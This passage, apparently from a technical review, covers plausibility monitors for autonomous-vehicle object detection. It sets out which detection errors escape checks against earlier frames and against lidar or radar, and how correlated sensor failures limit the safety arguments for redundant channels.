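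Yatbaz and colleagues tested the monitor on 6,019 nuScenes frames not used in training. A frame counted as wrong if CenterPoint reported no matching object within 3 metres of a labelled road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide. 918 frames (15%) were wrong by this definition. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor rated the frame with the miss as more suspicious 70.4% of the time. A similar monitor that used a single frame at a time did so 68.6% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. CenterPoint's own confidence did worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores.

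False alarms make such a monitor hard to use on its own. To find 80% of the frames with a miss, it had to flag 50% of the frames without one, so only about 22% of its alarms would be correct. To find 95%, it had to flag 76% of the frames without a miss, and about 18% of its alarms would be correct, barely more than the 15% from flagging every frame.

The monitor could predict a miss half a second ahead about as well as it could recognise a current one. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that persistent errors may contribute to this, since an object missed in one frame may still be missed in the next. If so, a check for flicker is least likely to find these misses. A lidar grid could do better because it provides direct evidence that something is there, and the 2022 results on PointPillars support this. But that test only covered distances up to 36 metres, and nearly all its objects had at least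 three lidar points, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### The results side by side

| Study | Source of errors | Check | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buerkle and colleagues, 2021 | Added to correct data in CARLA and nuScenes | Lidar grid | Over 90% of persistent position errors from 0.4 m (0.2 m cells) or 0.7 m (0.5 m cells) | No speed errors; hidden objects limit recall |
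| Buerkle and colleagues, 2021 | Added to correct data in CARLA | Motion history | Over 95% of rare position shifts above 0.4 m; speed errors above 2 m/s if transient and 6 m/s if constant | No persistent position errors |
| Kang and colleagues, 2020 | Real networks | Flicker, brief appearance, overlap, sensor agreement and consistency rules | 88–100% precision | Recall on network errors unknown; 50 alarms per rule |
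| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Added to KITTI labels | Learned positions and sizes; object loss; class changes | 79–100% recall, 84–99% precision | Researchers chose the mix of errors |
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Faster R-CNN on KITTI | The same | 685 of 786 alarms justified | Recall unknown |
| Buerkle and colleagues, 2022 | PointPillars on Lyft recordings | Filtered lidar grid | Misses cut from 90 to 4, ghosts up from 9 to 62 (threshold 0.5) | Same lidar for both; training and test frames from the same drives |
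| Aslam and colleagues, 2024 | Three arranged scenes with a model car | Camera and lidar lists compared | Correct in all three | No error rates; nothing moved |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, 2026 | CenterPoint on nuScenes | Network's internal values over four frames | 80% recall with 50% of good frames flagged | Not a check on the output; too many false alarms |

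## Which errors pass both checks?

The average error rate does not show how long errors last, and a check against earlier frames depends mostly on how long they last. Take a detector that misses a car in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in five given frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If a miss follows a miss 90% of the time, and the overall rate is still 10%, the probability is

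0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066.

At ten frames a second, a car that stays in view would go undetected for at least five frames in a row about once every three hours in the first case and about four times a minute in the second. A test that only counts missed frames would give both detectors the same score.

In the second case, the average gap lasts ten frames. A flicker rule that flags gaps of up to five frames would find 41% of the gaps, but those short gaps contain only 11% of the missed frames.

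Persistence weakens the M-of-N rule in a similar way. If a ghost appears in 5% of frames, independently from frame to frame, the three-of-five rule accepts it in about 0.12% of windows. If the ghost instead has a 90% chance of reappearing in the next frame, it appears in all of the first three frames of a window with probability 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, so the rule accepts it in at least 4% of windows and removes very little.

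### Why neighbouring frames fail together

If the training data contained nothing like the car ahead, the detector may miss it in frame after frame. Motro and Ghosh point out that neighbouring views are also nearly identical, so a miss in one frame is likely to repeat in the next.

Ghosts last for the same reason. Motro and Ghosh expect most of them to come from stationary things viewed from a particular angle, and to disappear once the vehicle has moved on. In one KITTI recording, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles beside the road together produce a false car for several frames. The detector's confidence is only about 0.15 each time. But a tracker that treats four such detections as independent evidence can become almost certain. In a simplified calculation, Motro and Ghosh give each detection a weight of 0.15 if a car is there, and give each further chance detection at the same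 spot a weight of 0.01. The probability that the car exists is then

0.15⁴ / (0.15⁴ + 0.01³) ≈ 0.998.

The mistake is to count one piece of evidence four times. One remedy is to track suspected ghosts as well, and to give each track a probability that its object is real. To handle misses, every track also has a second hidden property, whether the detector can currently find the object, which tends to stay the same from one frame to the next.

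They tested both changes on ten KITTI recordings with 281 vehicles. The score below is multi-object tracking accuracy, which starts at 100 and loses points for misses, ghosts and mixed-up identities:

| Detector | Both changes | Without the change for ghosts | Without the change for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar network (PointRCNN) | 86.6 | 81.4 | 86.4 |
| Simpler lidar detector (VoxelJones) | 74.7 | 60.6 | 73.4 |
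| Camera network with sparse lidar | 46.5 | 33.4 | 45.7 |

The change for ghosts improves results by 5 to 14 points, and the change for misses by at most 1.3. This makes sense because a tracker can learn to give a detection less weight but can't create one. At best, it keeps an object it was already tracking for a little longer.

The method also offers little protection for a stopped car that the detector reports with low confidence. It assumes that ghosts rarely move, so a doubtful detection becomes more credible once the tracker measures a speed. In one recording, this quickly identifies a real car travelling at over 6 metres per second, but a stopped car has no speed to measure. If the stopped car is straight ahead, the vehicle also keeps approaching it from the same angle, so the change of view that usually exposes a ghost hardly occurs.

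### Objects with no history

A pedestrian whom the detector has never reported has no track, so only a radar or lidar return can reveal her.

Motro and Ghosh's tracker accounts for undetected vehicles. It divides the ground into 3-metre squares and estimates how many unseen vehicles each might contain. At every time step, it spreads the estimates to neighbouring squares, since an unseen vehicle may be moving, and allows for new vehicles entering from outside the field of view. A planner could use this map to slow down near places where something may be hidden. A monitor could hardly use it to raise an alarm, because the map shows only where a vehicle could be, without evidence that one is there.

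Hidden objects are the hardest case. A pedestrian behind a parked van is usually invisible to the camera, lidar and radar. The detector hasn't strictly made an error, because she isn't visible in the frame, but the vehicle's object list is incomplete. If the detector reported her before she went behind the van, the tracker can keep predicting her position for a few tenths of a second. Otherwise both checks pass, and safety depends on the vehicle driving slowly enough to stop when she steps out.

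### Errors that stay consistent

Both checks can miss a wrong class on a correctly placed box. If the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame, the class never changes and the lidar confirms that something is there. The planner may then predict that the cyclist will cover 3 metres in the next two seconds instead of 10. A plausibility rule for speeds can expose the error once the supposed pedestrian moves at 5 metres per second, but not while the cyclist waits at a traffic light, when predicting how fast she could set off matters most.

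Lidar can't confirm what a sign means. If the detector misses a stop sign, the lidar may still detect a plate on a post beside the road, but a monitor that checks only for obstacles in the vehicle's path will ignore it.

Position errors can be just as consistent. Motro and Ghosh's tracker treats errors in position and size as random from frame to frame, and they concede that this isn't necessarily more realistic than assuming independent misses. The errors of their own camera network weren't all random, because the tracker had to store a lasting distance bias for each vehicle when they combined the network with lidar.

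A distance error that grows in proportion to distance is especially hard to find in the history. For example, a camera-based network might estimate distance from apparent size and misclassify a child 1.2 metres tall as an adult 1.7 metres tall. It would then place the child at 1.7 / 1.2 = 1.42 times the true distance, at 28 metres instead of 20. If the vehicle is approaching at 10 metres per second, then one second later the child is 10 metres away and the network reports 14.

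If the software calculates speed from these positions, it gets an approach speed of 14 metres per second, which fits the reported distances exactly. The child is standing still but seems to be running towards the vehicle at about 4 metres per second. That is fast but possible, so the acceleration and position tests both pass. A lidar grid can catch the error, because the child's real returns lie well in front of the reported box.

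### The Tempe crash

In the Tempe crash that Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite, the Uber vehicle's sensors detected the pedestrian, but its software kept changing how it classified her. A check that compares only whether objects are present would not have flagged an error, because the detector reported an object where there was one.

In a tracker that pairs only objects of the same class, each change of label starts a new track with no past positions from which to predict a path. Some illustrative numbers show how much a restart can cost. Let a pedestrian cross the road at 1.4 metres per second, and let each measured position have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. With two frames that are 0.1 seconds apart, the uncertainty in her speed is

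√2 × 0.2 / 0.1 ≈ 2.8 metres per second,

which is twice her walking speed. With two positions a full second apart, it is about 0.28 metres per second, and her movement across the road is clear.

A tracker that restarts every few frames never runs for that full second. It may have to use a default assumption, such as that an unfamiliar object beside the lane is standing still. The pedestrian walks 4.2 metres in three seconds, which is more than the width of a typical lane. A lidar check limited to the vehicle's path would confirm an obstacle only when she entered that path, and there might then be too little room to brake.

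A monitor that pairs boxes without using their class, like that of Chen and colleagues, can detect this error from the history, but not a constant wrong class. The tracker itself can avoid the damage by keeping an object's positions and speed when its label changes, since neither depends on the label.

### When the comparison itself is faulty

A monitor can also fail because the data it compares are wrong. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify faults in cameras, lidars and radars by cause:

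- Hardware faults are damage or wear, such as a cracked lens or a weakening laser.
- Environmental faults come from outside, such as fog, glare or mud on the sensor.
- Calibration faults are errors in the assumed position, direction or optical properties of a sensor.
- Software faults arise inside the sensor's own software and include lost, frozen and delayed frames.
- Synergistic faults are combinations of several causes that interact.

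According to Possenti and colleagues, the last three cause the most trouble for redundancy because they break the assumptions that sensors degrade independently and that their measurements fit together.

A calibration fault shifts everything a sensor measures, but the sensor still appears to work normally on its own. If the sensor is rotated out of alignment, the position error grows with distance, so a monitor may accept a nearby car and raise an alarm about a distant one, even though the detector recognised both correctly. Widening the tolerance to stop these false alarms will also let real position errors through.

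Possenti and colleagues consider gradual drift particularly insidious because the vehicle keeps driving while its sensors gradually stop agreeing. They recommend monitoring whether the sensors agree in order to detect it. The pattern of disagreement should help distinguish drift from detection errors. A single misplaced box suggests a detection error, while many boxes shifted in the same direction, with larger shifts at greater distances, suggest that a sensor has rotated. But if the detector and the monitor use the same lidar, a rotated lidar shifts the boxes and the grid together, and the comparison shows no difference.

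Frozen frames can make an output look exceptionally stable. If a vehicle is following a car at a constant distance of 30 metres when its camera starts repeating the last image, the detector keeps reporting the same box, just as it would if nothing had changed. If the car ahead then brakes at 7 m/s², it is 3.5 metres closer after one second, but the detector still reports 30 metres and the history contains no jump. A working lidar exposes the error because it detects the car's rear closer than the reported box.

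The history check works better when the vehicle is approaching something. If a stopped car has been getting 2 metres closer with every frame and its measured distance suddenly stops changing, its measured position no longer matches the predicted one.

A constant delay is harder to notice than a freeze. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds makes every stationary object appear 4 metres too far away. The tracks are still smooth, and if the lidar data arrive equally late, the two sensors agree. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking timestamps and frame order to detect such faults. The timestamp must record when the sensor took the measurement, because one added on arrival would make an old frame look new.

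Some conditions affect several sensors at once. Fog scatters both the light a camera needs and a lidar's laser beam, though radar copes with it well. Mud or ice can cover any of the three. Possenti and colleagues also describe combined faults, such as moisture entering a cracked camera lens, or fog affecting a lidar whose scanning mechanism is worn. The lidar example can leave shifting blind spots that are hard to tell from normal variation in a scene, so a diagnosis designed for single faults may miss them. Possenti and colleagues arrived at these combinations by pairing known faults on paper, and their taxonomy doesn't show how often they occur on the road.

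To help others test monitors, Possenti and colleagues published software with 94 routines that imitate faults in recorded data. It can delay camera images by up to 0.8 seconds or repeat old ones, and it labels every altered frame. They haven't calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors or run a plausibility monitor on the altered data. A monitor's score on this data would therefore show which faults it responds to, but not how many it would catch in service.

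Errors caused by fog or a low sun can also last for minutes. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five camera-based networks on stop signs, mostly in simulation, and found that these poor lighting conditions reduced performance most. They also calculate that a vehicle travelling at 48 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of one second, needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. Every further second without a detection adds 13 metres. Bad weather can therefore both delay detection and lengthen the braking distance.

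### What persistence does to driving

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) used simulations to compare scattered errors with lasting ones. A simulated vehicle had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, on which five cars had the right of way. Its controller looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the vehicle's speed to reach it. The researchers added errors to the object data that the controller received, rather than using errors from a real neural network. They ran 8,695 simulations without added errors and 9,661 with them.

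For intermittent errors, a random draw in every cycle, about every 14.5 milliseconds, determined whether the software added the error. For permanent errors, a single draw at the start determined whether the error was present for the whole run. Both groups used the same probabilities, from 1% to 50%, so the share of time with an error was about equal on average, but it was distributed differently.

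About 1% of the baseline runs ended in a collision. The odds of a collision were 2.34 times the baseline with intermittent errors (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 3.01) and 3.86 times the baseline with permanent errors (3.08 to 4.87). The two intervals do not overlap.

The figure for permanent errors understates how dangerous they were. The average probability that a run contained an added error was 18%, so about 82% of the runs in this group had none. If those runs had collisions at the baseline rate, roughly one in five of the runs with an added error must have ended in a collision. The intermittent errors might also do less harm in a real vehicle, where a tracker can bridge gaps of a few hundredths of a second.

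Nascimento and colleagues also report the vehicle's average minimum distance to other cars, which was 8.62 metres at baseline and 1.73 metres less in the group with permanent errors. Only 18% of the runs in that group were affected, so for the errors alone to explain the difference, they would have had to reduce the distance in the affected runs by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the baseline distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results seem sounder, because the odds of a collision at error probabilities of 1% and 5% did not differ significantly from the baseline.

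The kind of error mattered as well:

| Added error | Collision odds relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 |
| Ghost car | 2.23 |
| Delay | 1.81 |
| Distances wrong by a constant percentage | 1.46 (not significant) |

Misses raised the odds more than ghosts did, which supports the usual view that misses are more dangerous. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect. The proportional distance error is the same kind as in the example of the child. It may have done relatively little harm because, if the controller calculates speed from the wrong positions, a car that seems 42% too far away also seems 42% too fast, so its arrival time is unchanged. But the confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 2.74, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial effect.

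All these figures depend on the layout of one intersection. Rotating the reported positions by 10 degrees or more to the right raised the odds at least fourfold, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. The ranking of the errors could well differ on a motorway.

### The blind spots by error type

The table applies to a monitor that reads the detector's own output and has a working radar or lidar, except in the rows on sensor faults. It does not cover deliberate manipulation.

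| Error | Comparison with earlier frames | Comparison with radar or lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Miss lasting a few frames | Caught, usually when the object reappears | Sometimes caught: the object must return enough of the signal |
| Miss lasting seconds | Not caught if the gap exceeds the rule's limit or the tracker has deleted the track | Sometimes caught: duration doesn't matter, but a return is necessary |
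| Object never detected | Not caught: it has no history | Sometimes caught, for the same reason |
| Ghost lasting a few frames | Caught, but a real object that appears briefly looks the same | Sometimes caught: the sensor needs a clear view of an empty space |
| Persistent ghost | Not caught: it resembles a real stationary object | Sometimes caught: a pole or a reflection can seem to confirm it |
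| Class that keeps changing | Caught if the monitor pairs boxes without using their class | Not caught: something really is there |
| Constant wrong class | Sometimes caught, if the speed or size doesn't suit the class | Sometimes caught, if the shape doesn't suit the class |
| Sudden jump in position | Caught above the noise margin | Sometimes caught: hidden objects return nothing |
| Constant position error | Not caught: the track is smooth | Sometimes caught: a box too far away leaves returns uncovered, but one slightly too close may still cover them |
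| Constant speed error | Sometimes caught, if it is large enough to conflict with the positions | Sometimes caught by radar, along the line of sight only; not caught by a lidar grid |
| Distance and speed wrong by the same percentage | Not caught unless the motion becomes impossible | Sometimes caught, as for a constant position error |
| Object hidden from all sensors | Not caught if the detector never reported it; otherwise coasting helps briefly | Not caught: there is no return |
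| Miscalibrated sensor | Not caught if the shift is constant or grows slowly | Sometimes caught, but the alarm may blame a correct detection; not caught if detector and monitor share the sensor |
| Frozen or delayed frames | Sometimes caught: a freeze interrupts visible motion, while a constant delay doesn't | Caught if the other sensor is up to date and the error exceeds the tolerance; not caught if both are equally late |
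| Condition that blinds all sensors | Not caught if it lasts | Not caught: the monitor has no reliable evidence |

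## How much does a second sensor help if both can fail together?

A monitor that compares two sensors finds an error only when they disagree, so it can't detect errors that both make at the same time. If the sensors fail independently, the rate of these joint errors is easy to calculate. Suppose two channels, each a sensor plus the software that turns its measurements into objects, observe the same place. Each channel misses a real object 1% of the time and, when the place is empty, reports a ghost 1% of the time.

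If the system accepts an object that either channel reports, it misses an object only when both channels do, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But it also accepts every ghost from either channel, and the probability of at least one ghost is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If the system requires both reports, the two figures swap. A third channel allows a majority vote, which fails when at least two of the three are wrong:

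3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

| Rule | Misses | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two channels, the system can make one kind of error a hundred times rarer, but doing so nearly doubles the rate of the other kind. Adding a third channel to the vehicle and taking a majority vote makes both kinds more than thirty times rarer.

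A monitor that only raises an alarm can flag every disagreement, so it doesn't require a choice between the rules. In this example it catches 99% of the primary channel's misses. It also raises a false alarm whenever the second channel misses an object that the primary channel found. This happens as often as the monitor catches a real miss, so half of the alarms about real objects are false.

### The argument for independent channels

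Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020), in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, hold that perception can meet its safety requirements only through redundant sensor hardware, but that it is hard to specify how much redundancy a vehicle needs. The best-known attempt to quantify this comes from the driving technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, want sensing mistakes to cause at most one accident per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of recordings, about what 3.3 million cars produce in a year.

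They propose three subsystems instead, each based on a different technology and engineered separately. Each decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the majority wins. The argument doesn't need perfect independence. For every pair of subsystems, it requires that

P(both wrong) ≤ c · P(first wrong) · P(second wrong).

If the errors are independent, c = 1 is enough. With c = 5, the two subsystems may be wrong together up to five times as often as independence would predict. If each subsystem overlooks a danger with probability at most p, and reports a danger that isn't there with probability at most p, the vote goes wrong with a probability of at most

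6 · c · p².

The factor of 6 comes from multiplying three pairs of subsystems by two kinds of mistake. With p = 0.00001 and c = 1, the bound is 0.6 in a billion. Engineers could then test each subsystem separately on about 100,000 examples instead of testing the whole system on a billion.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect a small c. Radar works well in bad weather but can make errors because of irrelevant metal objects, and the reverse is true of cameras. Fog, rain and snow impair both cameras and lidars, but the camera may miss objects, whereas the lidar may report ghosts where its light reflects off airborne particles. These failures don't count as joint errors because the argument covers misses and ghosts separately.

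This argument is convincing for radar but weaker for lidar, because fog also scatters laser light, so the lidar can miss the same pedestrian as the camera. The paper gives no measurement of c for any pair of sensors.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, distinguishes redundant sensors from independent sensing channels. A common design merges camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the surroundings. The sensors overlap, but the software relies on all of them, so mud on the camera lens can spoil the whole picture. Weast would instead build one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, so that either can drive the vehicle if the other is unavailable.

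Weast's target is one safety-relevant sensing failure in 10 million hours. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which more than meets the target. A fleet of 100 vehicles could demonstrate the single-channel rate in a few months.

However, Weast overstates how much driving the alternative would require. Ten million hours at 30 miles per hour is 300 million miles, not the 30 billion given in the paper. A thousand cars driving around the clock would cover that in a little over a year. That is expensive but possible, although the test would have to start again after every software update.

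The choice of voting rule also depends on how dangerous ghosts are. Weast, like Buerkle and colleagues, treats them mainly as a comfort problem, so accepting a report from either channel is the obvious rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider them potentially dangerous at high speed, which favours a majority vote.

### What a small correlation does

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculate what happens when the failures are not independent. They describe the dependence with the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two channels that each fail with probability p, the definition is

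ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p · (1 − p)).

Solving for the joint failure, and treating 1 − p as 1 because p is small, gives

P(both fail) ≈ ρ · p + p².

The second term is the result for independent channels, and the first is the price of dependence. Suppose each channel misses one object in a thousand, so p = 0.001. The table gives the number of missed objects per million if the system accepts a report from either of two channels, and if it takes a majority vote among three:

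| Correlation ρ | Both of two channels miss | At least two of three miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 266 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 900 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 looks negligible, but it makes joint misses eleven times as frequent. At 0.6, the second channel removes only 40% of the misses, and a majority vote among three channels is hardly better than using one. (The correlation between pairs doesn't fully determine how three channels behave. The last column uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which some situations are harder than others for all channels.)

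*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) uses the same model for majority votes and gives a more intuitive reading of ρ. When errors are rare, ρ is approximately the probability that one sensor errs given that the other has. A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that the lidar channel also misses about one in a hundred of the objects that the camera channel misses, compared with one in a thousand if the channels were independent.

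This translates directly into a monitor's recall. If the two channels have the same miss rate, the share of the primary channel's misses that the second channel can reveal is

(1 − p) · (1 − ρ).

With p = 0.001, recall is 99.9% for independent channels, about 99% at a correlation of ρ = 0.01, and 40% at ρ = 0.6. A correlation of 0.01 is harmless for a monitor meant to catch most errors, but too high to support an argument that the vehicle fails less than once in a billion hours.

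In the notation of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, c is approximately 1 + ρ/p. With p = 0.00001, their bound stays below one in a billion only if c is at most 1.67, which limits the correlation ρ to about 0.000007. At a correlation of 0.01, c would be about 1,000 and the bound would be 600 in a billion. Weast's design tolerates somewhat more correlation, because its target is less strict and its channels may fail more often. But with ρ = 0.01, both channels would still fail together about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the target allows.

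### Correlation without a shared fault

Two channels can be correlated even if they share no parts and neither affects the other. It is enough that the same situations are hard for both. Suppose that fog makes up 1% of driving time. Each channel misses 5% of objects in fog and 0.05% otherwise, and within each kind of weather the misses are independent. The overall miss rate of each channel is

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.001,

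as in the table. The probability that both miss an object is

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025.

The joint miss rate is 25 times what independence would predict for two channels that each have a miss rate of 0.001, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.024. Nearly all the joint misses happen in fog. Not driving in fog would halve each channel's miss rate and make joint misses a hundred times rarer.

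Engineers can therefore gain a lot by identifying the conditions that are hard for both sensors and choosing sensors that perform poorly in different conditions. Possenti and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption for an isolated condition such as direct sunlight, which blinds a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. They do not consider it reasonable for software or calibration faults.

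### Networks that fail on the same images

In a neural-network channel, the hard situations may also include objects that are rare in training data or difficult to recognise. To find out how strongly such errors coincide, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to sort small colour photographs into ten kinds of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks had the same training images, the same architecture and the same method of setting initial weights.

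Only the training images made much difference:

| | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate training images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Even networks that shared no training images made many of the same mistakes. But their architectures differed only by one additional layer, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether two fundamentally different designs would also fail together.

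The researchers then sorted the test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45, depending on the pair and the dataset. In the most confident group, it was 0.99 or 1, so when one network got an image wrong, the other almost always did too. Some of those images may have been mislabelled or ambiguous, in which case the shared errors would not reflect the networks' quality. If the pattern is real, a second network in a monitor is least likely to reveal the errors that a confidence threshold lets through.

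Gottschalk and colleagues tried to train the networks to make different mistakes by adding a penalty whenever one network gave a high probability to the wrong answer that the other had chosen. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% by almost a percentage point. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from more than 91% to about 72%. The main tradeoff for fewer joint failures was more separate failures.

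Giving the networks different inputs worked better. In the experiment closest to using several sensors, five networks each received a flat image of the same three-dimensional digit, seen from a different angle. Without any penalty, the average correlation between their errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all saw the same image of a letter.

The next table shows how often at least a given number of the five networks were right. The columns for independent networks use the average accuracy of a single network, which was 91% for letters and about 75% for digits.

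| Networks that are right | Letters, same image | If independent | Digits, five views | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 96% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| At least two | 94% | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| At least three | 92% | 99% | 82% | 90% |
| At least four | 90% | 93% | 65% | 63% |
| All five | 85% | 62% | 39% | 24% |

(For letters, the paper's own column for independent networks doesn't fit the accuracy it states. It gives 32% for all five, but five independent networks that are each right 92.45% of the time would all be right about 68% of the time.)

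The gap in the first row is larger than the rounded figures show. Five independent networks would all misread a letter about six times in a million, but the real ones did so 4% of the time. For the five views, all the networks failed in 3% of cases instead of the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. In the last row, correlation is an advantage, because shared errors leave more images on which no network is wrong. A system that requires every channel to confirm an object therefore misses fewer objects if the channels' misses coincide.

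Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary and warn that they don't directly apply to cameras, lidars and radars, which differ physically far more than two views of a digit. The correlation between real sensors could well be lower, though it could be higher in bad weather, since the digits contain no fog, rain or dirt. Still, the experiments make it hard to defend independence as a default assumption, and anyone who relies on it should have to provide evidence.

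### Why a small correlation is hard to prove

Redundancy appeals to safety engineers largely because it seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how many labelled images would be needed to show directly that a vehicle's perception is safe enough. Their most favourable estimate starts from Germany's 2019 rate of one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres and counts one image per 10 metres driven. They require the automated vehicle to be ten times safer than a human driver and allow perception errors to cause half of the remaining fatal accidents. Reaching 95% statistical confidence then triples the number of images needed, even if no accident occurs during the test.

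The result is 1.5 trillion images. At €0.775 an image, the lowest labelling cost in the paper, the test would cost about a third of Germany's annual economic output. Redundant channels change the calculation as follows. The last column multiplies the number of images by the same labelling cost:

| Test | Images | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | €40 million |
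| Two channels, ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million | €1.2 million |
| Three channels, ρ = 0.01 | 5 billion | €4 billion |

If the two channels fail independently, the test is practical for a car maker. If their failures have a correlation of 0.01, it requires about 700 times as much data. At 0.6 there is no saving, because testing the two channels separately requires additional data.

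Engineers still have to show that the correlation is low. Gottschalk and colleagues prove that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so showing that ρ is as small as p takes on the order of 1/p² images. Independent channels fail together at a rate of p², and demonstrating that rate directly also takes on the order of 1/p² images.

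A count of failures leads to the same result. If an event doesn't occur in N independent trials, its probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Each channel misses one object in a thousand, and the engineers look at the objects that the camera channel missed to see whether the radar channel missed them as well. Suppose that they find no shared miss:

| Claim about the radar channel | Camera misses needed | Objects to check |
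|---|---|---|
| Shares at most 10% of the camera's misses | 30 | 30,000 |
| Shares at most 1% | 300 | 300,000 |
| Shares at most 0.1%, as if independent | 3,000 | 3 million |

Showing directly that the pair misses at most one object in a million also takes three million objects. In the first two rows, a team needs only a moderate amount of data to show that a second sensor catches at least 90% or 99% of the first one's misses. That is enough to justify a monitor, even if it can't prove an extreme level of safety. The misses have to be separate events, so a car that goes undetected for thirty frames in a row counts as roughly one miss.

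Berk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for three identical sensors with a majority vote. Their target is one error in 10 million hours. If the sensors are independent, each may err once every 20 hours, and 40 hours of test driving without an error are enough to demonstrate this with 95% probability. If the sensors always fail together, the test takes 19.2 million hours. If the correlation is no higher than 0.0001, the test takes at most 5,900 hours, but the researchers expect that proving such a low correlation would take longer than the test it was meant to shorten.

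They also warn that a correlation of 0.00001 can raise the system's error rate by a factor of about seven million. This is true in their example, where each sensor errs only once in 10 million hours, but the system's error rate without correlation is extremely low. With the correlation, the system would still err about 30,000 times less often than a single sensor.

### What counts as failing together

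The calculations also depend on how close together two errors must be to count as one joint failure. Berk and colleagues use a single measurement cycle of 50 milliseconds, Gottschalk and colleagues use one kilometre of driving, and Weast uses one hour. A shorter window makes independent errors less likely to coincide, so redundancy appears to help more.

The window should match how long the errors last. In the 40-hour example, each sensor errs once every 20 hours. If an error lasts one second instead of one cycle, two of the three sensors will be wrong at the same moment about four times in a million hours, roughly 40 times the target, even though they fail independently. For errors lasting a few seconds, Weast's one-hour window is cautious, because two failures in the same hour would rarely overlap. It is less cautious if mud covers a camera for the rest of the journey.

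### Measurements on real sensors

Measured correlations between the errors of real cameras, lidars and radars would largely answer this question, but they are hard to obtain because engineers can't see joint misses in ordinary recordings. If the camera and the radar both miss a pedestrian, their object lists agree, and only a human labeller or a better sensor can reveal the error.

Research on real sensors has instead focused on estimating how reliable each one is. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) proposed a statistical method for doing this with redundant sensors and no labelled data, and tested it in simulation. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to recordings from five sensors with an overlapping view. The resulting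 estimates agreed with human labels and high-resolution lidar data to within an order of magnitude.

An order-of-magnitude estimate is useful for deciding which of two sensors is better, but it is far too coarse to confirm a correlation of 0.01, let alone 0.000007. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) continued work on the method. From 2020 to 2022, a project at the German university FAU aimed to extend a mathematical model of error bursts and of dependence between two sensors to larger sets of sensors. Such a model can calculate the effect of a given dependence, but the dependence itself still has to be measured on the road.

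Labelled driving recordings provide some of the data needed to estimate how often two sensors fail together. In Cao and colleagues' test on nuScenes, for example, counting the objects that both detectors missed would give a correlation between their failures, and separate counts by distance, weather and object type would show the conditions in which they fail together. But the camera detector missed about half of all cars and trucks, so the correlation would mostly describe common misses and might not hold for the rare failures of a detector good enough for a self-driving car.

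## Do the checks hold against deliberate attack?

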